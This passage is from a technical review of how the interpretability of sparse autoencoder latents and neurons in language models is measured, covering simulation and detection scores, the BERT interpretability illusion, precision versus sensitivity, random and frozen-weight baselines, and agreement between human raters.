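A similar problem affects simulation. For 400 of the neurons from 2023, Chen tried a rule that predicts the same activation on every token of the five top-activating passages and zero everywhere else. Its average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Unlike the rule, GPT-4 was not told which passages were the strongest. A simulator could therefore score higher than GPT-4 by recognising the right passages, without identifying which tokens in them activate the neuron.

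Chen found no sign that the language models had used the position of the marks, although very few items could have shown this if it had happened. A separate test with one simulator did not show that such clues change which latents score highest. The results give more reason to distrust absolute scores than rankings.

A simple control is to score each latent with another latent's explanation. When Chen did this on passages cut at random positions, the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.194 to 0.019. So even a small model uses the explanation, and the drop is a better measure of the explanation's contribution than the score alone.

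Yes-or-no tests also ignore how strongly a latent fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a test called DAME, in which a language model reads an explanation and orders three passages with low, medium and high activation. Guessing gets the full order right one time in six. They tried it on 80 artificial latents, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped the medium and high activations. DAME gave the correct explanation the higher score for all 80 latents, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. Yes-or-no scoring was bound to do poorly because they designed each pair of explanations to differ only in the activation strengths described. The experiment also doesn't show how often real explanations make this mistake.

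### What a low score means

Paulo and Belrose's objection, that a low score may be due to a weak explainer, matters less as explainers improve. In 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. Paulo and colleagues later found that explanations by Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly as well as those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that both scored about as well as a human's. The explainer's ability was probably no longer the main limit on scores for the latents they studied.

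An explainer given only top-activating examples tends to write concise explanations that miss much of what activates the latent more weakly. Giving it examples from the whole activation range can make the explanations too vague. Testing explanations only on top-activating examples would not reveal that they miss weaker activations, and might give them higher scores for it.

An experiment from the 2023 study suggests that the neurons' low scores were also partly due to the neurons themselves. The researchers started from random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL and repeatedly adjusted them to make their explanations score higher. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, while neurons in the same layer scored 0.147. The method could therefore produce high scores for suitable directions. However, because the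 researchers optimized the directions for high scores, some may have scored well because of quirks in the simulator rather than because they represented a real concept.

The view also assumes that a latent's meaning fits into a short description. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, relax this assumption by giving each unit five descriptions. They take 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sort them into five groups of similar texts, and have a language model describe each group. To test a description, they have a language model generate ten texts that fit it, and compare the unit's activations on these with those on 1,000 random texts. The score is the share of pairs of one generated and one random text in which the generated text activates the unit more strongly, so chance is 0.5.

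For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4's single explanations from 2023. Some of this gain comes from picking the best of five. With only ten written texts, the scores of meaningless descriptions would vary by about 0.09 around 0.5, and the best of five would average about 0.61. The average over all five descriptions was 0.65, hardly better than GPT-4's single explanations.

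For latents, the best of five descriptions did no better than the single description from an earlier method. It scored 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.54 in Gemma 2, compared with 0.57 and 0.58. If the reason were that latents rarely have several meanings, the single descriptions should have scored much better. The measure may partly explain the low scores, because the formula in the paper gives no credit for ties, which are common since latents are inactive on most text. A latent that fires on half of the written texts and 5% of the random ones would score about 0.49, compared with about 0.73 if ties counted as half.

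Some latents are hard to describe because researchers look at the text that activates them instead of their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its detection score was a mediocre 0.6. They propose intervention scoring for such latents, in which they activate the latent artificially while the model writes. The score is the increase in the probability a language model assigns to the explanation when given this text instead of the model's normal output. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure, so some of them probably have a clear meaning that tests based on input text miss.

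*FADE* (2025), by Puri, Jain and colleagues, tries to identify why a description and a latent do not match. It measures whether text written to fit the description activates the latent, whether passages that strongly activate the latent contain the described concept, whether the latent stays inactive when the concept is absent, and whether strengthening the latent makes the concept appear in the model's output.

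Checking a description against both new text and the passages that activate the latent most strongly can show how the description is wrong. Suppose the description is "Arabic text" but the latent fires only on Arabic poetry. Its top passages will all be Arabic, but most new Arabic text will not activate it, so the description is too broad and can be narrowed. If the description is "recipes" and the latent also fires on football reports, new recipes will activate it, but many of its top passages will have nothing to do with cooking, so the description is incomplete.

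The description "recipes and football reports" could perfectly predict the activations of a latent that fires on both. That is enough for someone who only wants to know when the latent will fire. But the latent still has two unrelated meanings, which is the problem sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve. A prediction score therefore needs a limit on how many separate concepts a description may list, and neither simulation nor detection includes one.

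## The view that an impression of meaning is weak evidence

Suppose a person reads ten passages that strongly activate a latent, and all ten mention coffee. The latent could detect coffee, but it could also fire on every word that starts with "coff", or only on coffee that somebody is about to drink. A reader who settles on "coffee", the obvious answer, will probably feel sure of it because all ten examples fit.

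Sceptics accept that many latents look meaningful, but object that a convincing list of examples fits several interpretations of the latent, most of them wrong. They give little weight to a rater's confidence and ask for text that could prove the rater wrong, such as text from another source or text that fits the interpretation but does not activate the latent.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

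The best-known demonstration concerns neurons rather than latents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most.

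Neuron 221 seemed to have a different clear meaning in each collection described. The Quora questions that activated it most asked what particular songs mean, including one by Johnny Cash. Its top sentences from the question-answering dataset opened with a date and reported an event, such as the ramming of a German bomber in September 1940. Its top sentences from the novels described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

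To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences themselves, with two people annotating each set. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. For comparison, they included the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
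|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators seldom agreed that random sentences had a pattern, which suggests they were not simply inventing patterns. But the patterns changed from one collection to the next, and the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four. That average may slightly overstate the change between collections, because annotators could record several patterns for one set, and one of them recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

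Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore often come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, even if the direction itself means nothing. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest neighbourhood in the Quora questions has little in common with the furthest one in the novels. They also attributed some patterns to the annotators' imagination.

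They also found directions whose meaning stayed the same across the collections. In 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word that they checked, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. So the study is not evidence that meanings in BERT are always unstable, and it does not show how many latents would fail the same test. But neither a second rater nor more time spent on the same Quora questions would have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

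### Precision and sensitivity

An interpretation can fail because the latent fires on text that doesn't fit it, or because the latent stays off on text that does. Precision and sensitivity measure these failures separately:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit and activate the latent}}{\text{all texts that activate the latent}}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{texts that fit and activate the latent}}{\text{all texts that fit}}$$

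As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a latent seems to detect harmful requests.

| | Latent fires | Latent is off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 10 | 98,990 | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The latent has a precision of 95%, because 190 of the 200 requests that activate it are harmful. Its sensitivity is 19%, because it activates on only 190 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so anyone who used it as an alarm would miss about four harmful requests out of five. A rater who sees 20 of the activating requests will find that about 19 are harmful, and will reasonably rate the latent highly. A detection test with random negatives would not reveal the low sensitivity either. A judge given the explanation "harmful requests" would accept 95% of the activating requests and reject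 over 99% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 97%.

Anthropic found cases of this among its own published examples. In July 2024, its researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's research site, that they had tested latents highlighted in "Scaling Monosemanticity", including ones for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude rated how relevant snippets of text were to each concept, and the researchers spot-checked the ratings. The latents usually did not fire anywhere in the most relevant snippets. For example, the tourist attraction latent did not fire anywhere in a passage about the temple of Angkor Wat that Claude had rated 9 for relevance.

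### Testing explanations for both kinds of error

OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, which let other researchers measure both errors. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, making those explanations among the best available.

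To find false positives, where an explanation wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation. They then checked the sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

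On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their explanations (sensitivity, as defined above), and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted those explanations (precision). Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the explanation as a predictor of the neuron.

One neuron's explanation was "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but generally missed days that did not follow the word "on". It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, responded about as strongly when the researchers replaced words like "negligible" with opposites such as "drastic". A rater who saw only small changes in the top examples would have had no reason to suspect this.

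OpenAI's simulation score predicted these errors poorly. Across the 300 neurons, its correlation with a combined measure of precision and sensitivity was −0.1. An explanation can therefore score above 0.8 and still be bad. The result does not show that simulation is useless for telling good explanations from bad ones, because all of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and any correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

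As with the latent for "stop", random text seldom reveals that an explanation is too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random passages in OpenAI's test, so the explanation could easily get a perfect score.

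The precision of 0.50 may somewhat understate the quality of GPT-4's explanations, because any activation above zero counted. GPT-4 had based the explanations on strong activations, and some of the text that didn't fit them may have activated the neurons only weakly. The sensitivity figure is harder to explain this way, because the neurons didn't fire at all on a third of the text that did fit.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's output. For example, they had the model complete "The capital of Canada is" with some activations copied from a prompt about another country, and checked whether it named that country's capital. Copying neurons with explanations about locations changed the answer about as often as copying randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words changed it much more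 often, so the model had neurons that mattered for the task, but the explanations were not a good way to find them.

### Writing new text for a latent

When a latent stays off on text that fits its explanation, the fault may lie with the explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a method that avoids this problem by leaving explanations out:

1. Collect 15 passages that activate the latent: 10 of the strongest, and 5 drawn with a probability that depends on activation strength. Keep ten tokens on either side of the active token.
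2. Show these passages to GPT-4.1 mini with the active tokens marked, and have it write ten new ones that share whatever the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the new passages through the original model and count how many activate the latent. If eight of the ten do, its sensitivity is 0.8.

The team first applied the method to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and fired on at least 90% of their own shortened passages.

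Most of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 had high sensitivity, but 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The researchers describe this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, though 82 is only about 6% of the group. The share for the whole dictionary could be much higher, because the exclusions had already removed about four fifths of the sample, including the rare latents and those that need a longer context.

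The method works only if the new passages resemble the old ones. To check this, human annotators compared 102 passages with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 new passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 that did activate it. They rated all 16 passages written for other latents as weakly related or unrelated. With so few passages, the check could have missed a moderate difference, but it rules out irrelevant text as the cause of most of the failures.

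The annotators could still have overlooked the property that matters. If they had seen the weekday neuron's examples, they might have accepted a sentence about Thursday without noticing that "on" was missing. The neuron would then be consistent, and the annotators would have misread it. The sceptics' point would hold either way, since the annotators' impression would not have told them when the neuron fires.

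Low sensitivity scores can also result from how the test passages were written. Eight latents had a sensitivity of zero despite high interpretability scores. For three of them, GPT-4.1 mini had started its passages with the word meant to activate the latent, so the lack of preceding context may explain the failures.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Among the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The team found the same decline in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, trained on two language models. These included the Matryoshka autoencoder, which its developers had built to avoid problems that come with size.

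The trend remained after the team corrected for differences in how often latents fire. A possible cause is that latents in larger dictionaries have narrower meanings, like the separate base64 latents. A language model given 15 examples may miss some restrictions and write a description that is slightly too broad. The effect would be the same if more specific latents absorbed a general latent's cases.

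### Coffee and coffins

Sceptics also question machine-written descriptions, because most people who use a public dictionary read only the descriptions. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of "Scaling Monosemanticity" with the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B.

The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 with the description "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It activated more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Latents for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their descriptions implied.

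Some latents did not match their descriptions. One in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", fired on the letters "coff", and so also on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A supposed Morocco latent responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel", and a latent for exposure to hazards responded to photographic exposure. A latent described as references to climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens.

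Descriptions were also a poor way to tell latents apart. For five coffee latents in the same layer, the researchers chose ten terms to match each description, such as "WiFi" for the latent about café culture. If the descriptions were accurate, each latent should have responded most strongly to its own terms, but there was no such pattern overall.

Ronge and colleagues used these examples to challenge Anthropic's claim that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features. By their standard, an interpretable latent must fire reliably in response to a human concept, and changing the latent must change that concept in the output. They agree that many latents could meet this standard while others fail. But they object that a description does not show whether a latent meets the standard, and that published examples favour the successes, so nobody knows how common the failures are.

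The complaint about descriptions is convincing, but the "coff" latent is weak evidence against interpretability itself. A person who sees "coffee" and "coffin" together will understand the latent immediately, and could predict its activations better than those of most latents. It fails only if interpretable latents must match concepts people already use, which is a stricter requirement than any test described so far. The researchers acknowledge that their cases are examples, not a representative sample, so they cannot say how common such failures are.

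### What better tests can answer

Sampling weaker activations, as the 2023 rubric did, addresses some of these objections. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimated by eye that the Golden Gate Bridge latent matches its name in less than 10% of its activations. Examples from the full range of activations would show this mismatch, and a careful researcher could then claim only that strong activations indicate the bridge.

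In the comments on the critique, one person defended the emphasis on strong activations because they affect the model's predictions most, a similar argument to the one Bricken and colleagues had made. An August 2024 Anthropic update on the Transformer Circuits Thread similarly used a score that weights each example by its activation. Such a score is little help to someone who wants to shut a system down whenever its "code error" latent fires. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, and a high one would miss errors.

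Held-out tests guard against the BERT illusion only if the new text comes from a different source. An explanation of neuron 221 based on Quora questions about songs could do well on other Quora questions and fail completely on novels. Automated scoring would not detect this failure, because the test passages usually come from the same corpus as the examples the explanation was based on. Adding a second corpus would take little extra work.

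Matched negatives, like the earlier passage about the bus stop, can expose overly broad explanations. But researchers can include only the negatives they think of or know how to search for. These negatives also do not show how often a latent misses its concept, because researchers decide how many such cases to include.

Only the objection about sensitivity therefore stands. Measuring sensitivity requires text chosen for its meaning, regardless of whether the latent fires on it, and most interpretability scores use no such text. Anthropic's researchers suggested that several latents might cover a concept together, and they found latents that fired where the highlighted ones had not, but they could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way. Until someone has measured a latent's sensitivity, its failure to fire is not good evidence that a concept is absent, even though its activation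 may be good evidence that the concept is present.

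## Are latents more interpretable than neurons and random directions?

An interpretability score means little without a comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists simulation scores for the first five latents of one dictionary. They average 0.31, where perfect predictions would score 1. Even that low score would be a large improvement if neurons in the same layer averaged 0.1. A high score also needs a comparison, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection accuracy of 0.88 for a dictionary whose directions had to stay close to random starting values.

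Researchers have compared latents with several other kinds of unit, and each comparison tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Baseline | What it is | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The network's own units | Whether the autoencoder improves on what was already there |
| Random directions | Arbitrary combinations of neurons | Whether almost any direction would look interpretable |
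| Principal components (PCA) | Perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most | Whether fitting directions to the data is enough, without sparsity |
| Independent components (ICA) | Directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible | Whether an older method finds equally good directions |
| Clusters | Directions through the centres of groups of similar activations | Whether latents do more than collect similar inputs |
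| Partly frozen dictionaries | Autoencoders with some weights held at or near random values | Whether learning those weights makes a difference |

Results for neurons depend on where they are in the network. In the part of a layer called the MLP, an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. The residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to, has no such step. Cunningham and colleagues found its individual dimensions no more interpretable than random directions, so a latent can be more interpretable than they are without being very interpretable.

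The comparison also depends on which neurons the researchers choose. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues that methods for explaining single neurons typically work only for those that are highly selective for some concept. Latents would therefore look less impressive next to neurons hand-picked for their selectivity than next to random ones.

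### Random directions and components in language models

Cunningham and colleagues compared latents in the residual stream of a small language model with four baselines: individual dimensions, random directions, PCA and ICA. They tested 150 units of each kind. Language models did all the rating. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five text fragments that strongly activated a unit. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, a total of only 640 tokens per score.

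In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than any baseline. ICA, the best baseline, had roughly caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that late latents may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. This is plausible, but their scores still support the claim about latents only for part of the network.

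ICA probably did well because it looks for directions whose activations don't follow a normal distribution. When many unrelated concepts each contribute a little to a direction, their sum is roughly normal, but a direction that matches one rare concept is usually near zero and occasionally very high. Latents with more lopsided activations tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of about 0.2).

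The choice of units may have affected the comparison. The procedure skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments, which removed the rarest latents. If these are hard to interpret, as Bricken and colleagues believed theirs were, skipping them makes the dictionary look more interpretable than it is. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, an earlier write-up of the work, reports that the team took the "first" units from each dictionary. The order is arbitrary for latents and neurons, but PCA ranks its components by size, so the PCA sample contained only the largest ones.

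In the MLP, many latents scored higher than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to be scored. The average score of those latents does not measure how much of the layer's activity they explain.

OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL also used random directions, but only as starting points for the optimised ones described earlier. According to Bau Lab, the average score of the optimised directions was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. This suggests that a dictionary can outscore the neurons without having found the best directions available, but it doesn't show how interpretable random directions are.

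In the BERT study described earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators agreed on a pattern about as often for random directions as for neurons. The study did not include latents, and its results may not hold for other models. But it shows why finding that people see a pattern in, say, 85% of latents would be weak evidence on its own. If raters saw only top examples, they might see a pattern in nearly as many random directions.

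The best human comparison of latents and neurons is still Anthropic's blind rating, with medians of 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* made a much less formal comparison by looking up the neurons and latents in GPT-2 small that responded most to a piece of text. Only four of the top 25 neurons matched the text, while 24 of the top 25 latents did, and the other latent matched "insight" instead of "insights". The author knew which units were latents, so this is closer to a demonstration than a test. It is relevant to looking up what a model is responding to, but it doesn't show how interpretable a typical latent is.

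### Clusters in an image model

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found that a simple clustering method scored higher than a sparse autoencoder on their interpretability index. The index measures the similarity of the five images that activate a direction most strongly. It uses LPIPS, which compares how another image network represents two pictures. The comparison used no human raters or written explanations.

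They studied an early layer, with 256 neurons, of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs from ten categories. K-means clustering divides the layer's activation vectors into a chosen number of groups with similar vectors, and the centre of each group serves as a direction. These directions scored higher than neurons, PCA, ICA and another standard decomposition. Their average score was −0.0159, where higher is better, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The units are arbitrary, so it is hard to say whether a person would notice the difference.

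Klindt and colleagues checked their measure against people's choices in Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's forced-choice test, described earlier. In early layers, LPIPS predicted these choices moderately well, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. However, the human data covered only individual neurons, in a version of ResNet-50 trained on different images, so no one had judged the cluster directions or the autoencoder's latents.

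The index may also favour clusters because it measures how alike the five images furthest along a direction look. K-means groups images that the layer represents similarly, and in an early layer these often share colours and textures, so the five images for a cluster are likely to look alike. A latent that fires on anything with wheels would score badly because a bicycle and a lorry look quite different, even though people would understand the latent at once. In a further test that used simpler and more abstract kinds of similarity, the clusters' advantage over neurons was largest for colour and smallest for object category.

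Another of their results is a stronger argument against relying on neurons. They divided the 256 neurons into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half and ran K-means on each. The directions from the two halves scored about equally well. So by this index, neurons that look meaningless individually can still form interpretable combinations, regardless of the method used to find them.

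### Matching how often units fire

The comparison between latents and neurons is not quite fair, because neurons fire much more often. A latent's encoder adds an offset, which Cunningham and colleagues found was always negative in practice. This offset acts as a threshold, so the latent stays off unless the input points strongly in its direction. Neurons in these comparisons usually have no such threshold, and a random direction counts as active on about half of all inputs.

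A threshold alone can make a unit look far more interpretable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of tokens are about sailing. A neuron's activation is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 3 if the token is about sailing. If the neuron counts as firing whenever its activation is above a threshold *t*, the share of its firings that are about sailing is:

$$\text{precision}(t) = \frac{0.02\,\Phi(3-t)}{0.02\,\Phi(3-t) + 0.98\,\Phi(-t)}$$

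Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With a threshold of 0, the neuron fires on 51% of tokens, and 4% of those are about sailing. Raising the threshold to 2.5 makes it fire on 2% of tokens, and 69% of those are about sailing. A rater would probably call the first version meaningless and the second a fairly good sailing detector, even though both use the same direction.

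Cunningham and colleagues show a real example of this pattern. The position in the residual stream that best represents apostrophes has many apostrophes among its strongest activations but few among its moderate and weak ones, while the latent they compare it with fires mostly on apostrophes. The contrast would have been smaller if they had kept only the position's strongest activations.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the threshold explains the latents' advantage over PCA and ICA. On each input, they kept only the *K* most active components and set the rest to zero, with *K* equal to the average number of active latents in a dictionary of the same size. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the latents' advantage. The match is only on average, since a few large components could take most of the *K* places while others rarely fire. They applied this control only to PCA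 and ICA, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between latents and neurons would remain.

The choice of test passages also affects the comparison. When half the passages strongly activate a latent and half are random, latents that rarely activate have an advantage, because their activations on random text are nearly all zero and easy to predict. When all the passages are random, these latents are at a disadvantage, because few passages activate them. Cunningham and colleagues tried both. All scores were lower with random passages alone, but latents still scored higher than the baselines, most clearly in early layers. Since the two tests are biased in opposite directions, the choice of passages probably doesn't explain the latents' higher scores.

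Researchers could compare latents with neurons directly by pairing each latent with a random neuron, raising the neuron's threshold until both fire on the same share of tokens, and giving both to the same raters. This would also make blind ratings more credible, since raters could no longer recognise a neuron by how much of the text is highlighted.

Neurons with thresholds are the right baseline for deciding whether an autoencoder has found better directions. But in the sailing example, the higher threshold discards 96% of the neuron's activations, and the network may use many of them. A test of the broader question of whether people can understand neurons as the network uses them should therefore include the weak activations.

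### Dictionaries with random weights

Korznikov and colleagues held part of an autoencoder's weights at or near random values and trained the rest as usual. If interpretability scores depend on whether the autoencoder has learned meaningful directions, these partly random dictionaries should score much lower than fully trained ones.

Researchers built three kinds of sparse dictionary that keep some weights at or near their random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, every latent's direction is random and stays fixed. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, a direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine what a latent responds to are random, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

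The main experiments used the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time, and was trained on 500 million tokens. The interpretability scores cover 200 random latents from each dictionary, excluding those that fired on fewer than one token in a million. Language models again did the rating, this time by detection. GPT-4o mini described each latent from up to 15 strongly activating passages. A separate GPT-4o mini then used the description to judge whether the latent fired on each of 100 passages, 50 that activated it at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. The score is the share of correct judgments, so guessing scores 0.50.

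With BatchTopK, a design that keeps a fixed average number of latents active, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 (the abstract gives 0.87). The 0.02 gap is too small to interpret. The team ran this test only once, and if scores varied between latents with a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.012. The gap is also smaller than the effect of some routine choices. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average detection scores for one small model ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections.

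The soft-frozen result is less surprising given that the dictionary's encoder was trained. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the interpretability test depends only on when it fires. The dictionary can therefore score well because of what its encoder learned, even if its decoder directions are nearly random.

The directions are also not entirely random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so training could align a latent with a concept far better than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given concept's direction has virtually no chance of lying within reach of any latent, which rules out an exact match but not partial alignment.

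The frozen encoder is a better test of whether random latents are interpretable. It had the same average number of active latents as the trained dictionary, so a typical latent in either fired on about 0.2% of tokens. This is close to the frequency-matched comparison that was missing for random directions. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The trained dictionary averaged 0.90, so at least two thirds of its latents must have scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore made a substantial difference, even with matched frequencies and a language model as the rater.

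Still, 30% is high for latents whose responses come from random weights. A rare latent with a random direction may fire only on a small group of similar passages, which a language model can often describe. Korznikov and colleagues read the passages that activated some of the highest-scoring latents and recognised themes such as deadlines and kind personal qualities. A dictionary with random parts can therefore produce a handful of convincing examples, though these were the best cases and may not be typical of random latents.

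They also compared the dictionaries on three other measures. Variance explained measures reconstruction. Probing tests how well a single latent can identify a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The table shows the BatchTopK results.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
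|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained dictionaries on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and neither did well on both. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. A more accurate summary is that some partly random dictionaries come close to trained ones on some measures. That is enough to support the paper's main recommendation to report such baselines alongside any new autoencoder.

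Another experiment, with the image model CLIP, comes closer to a human comparison. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with completely untrained ones by looking at images that activated latents at four strengths. They used only latents that fired less than 0.1% of the time, which removes much of the difference in frequency. In two of the four layers, some trained latents seemed clearer than the untrained ones. In the other two, many trained latents were ambiguous. They did not score the latents, so a blind comparison with independent raters would be a natural next step.

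Another kind of baseline randomises the language model rather than the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each dictionary and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In many settings the scores were similar, particularly for the larger models, although a control that replaced each token's representation with fresh noise scored close to chance. The latents from random models could still be interpretable, because text has structure of its own and a random network can preserve enough of it for a latent to fire consistently on one word. As with Anthropic's scrambled model, high scores are therefore weak evidence of what the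 model learned. The trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random models mostly responded to one or a few.

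## Do raters agree, and do they see patterns that are not there?

Most human ratings of latents rest on one person's judgment. Jermyn alone scored the units in Anthropic's blind rating, and in the study of gated autoencoders by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, each latent had a single rater. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors rated 30 random latents per dictionary between them. They warned that the method relies heavily on subjective judgment and said they expected errors in both directions. A second, independent set of ratings would show how much such results depend on the rater.

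### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to compare two raters is to count how often they give the same answer. This percentage can mislead, because two people who ignore the latents completely will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of latents on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

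Suppose two raters each call 90% of latents interpretable. If their answers are unrelated, both will say "interpretable" for 81% of latents (0.9 × 0.9) and "not interpretable" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They will agree on 82% of latents by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero. The table shows the kappa for 90% agreement when both raters say "interpretable" more or less often.

| Share each rater calls interpretable | Agreement by chance | Kappa if they agree on 90% |
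|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the two annotators of each set gave the same answer 82% of the time for random directions, but they never agreed that a set had no pattern. Kappa works out at zero or slightly below. For neurons they agreed only a little more often, 92% of the time, but kappa is about 0.7.

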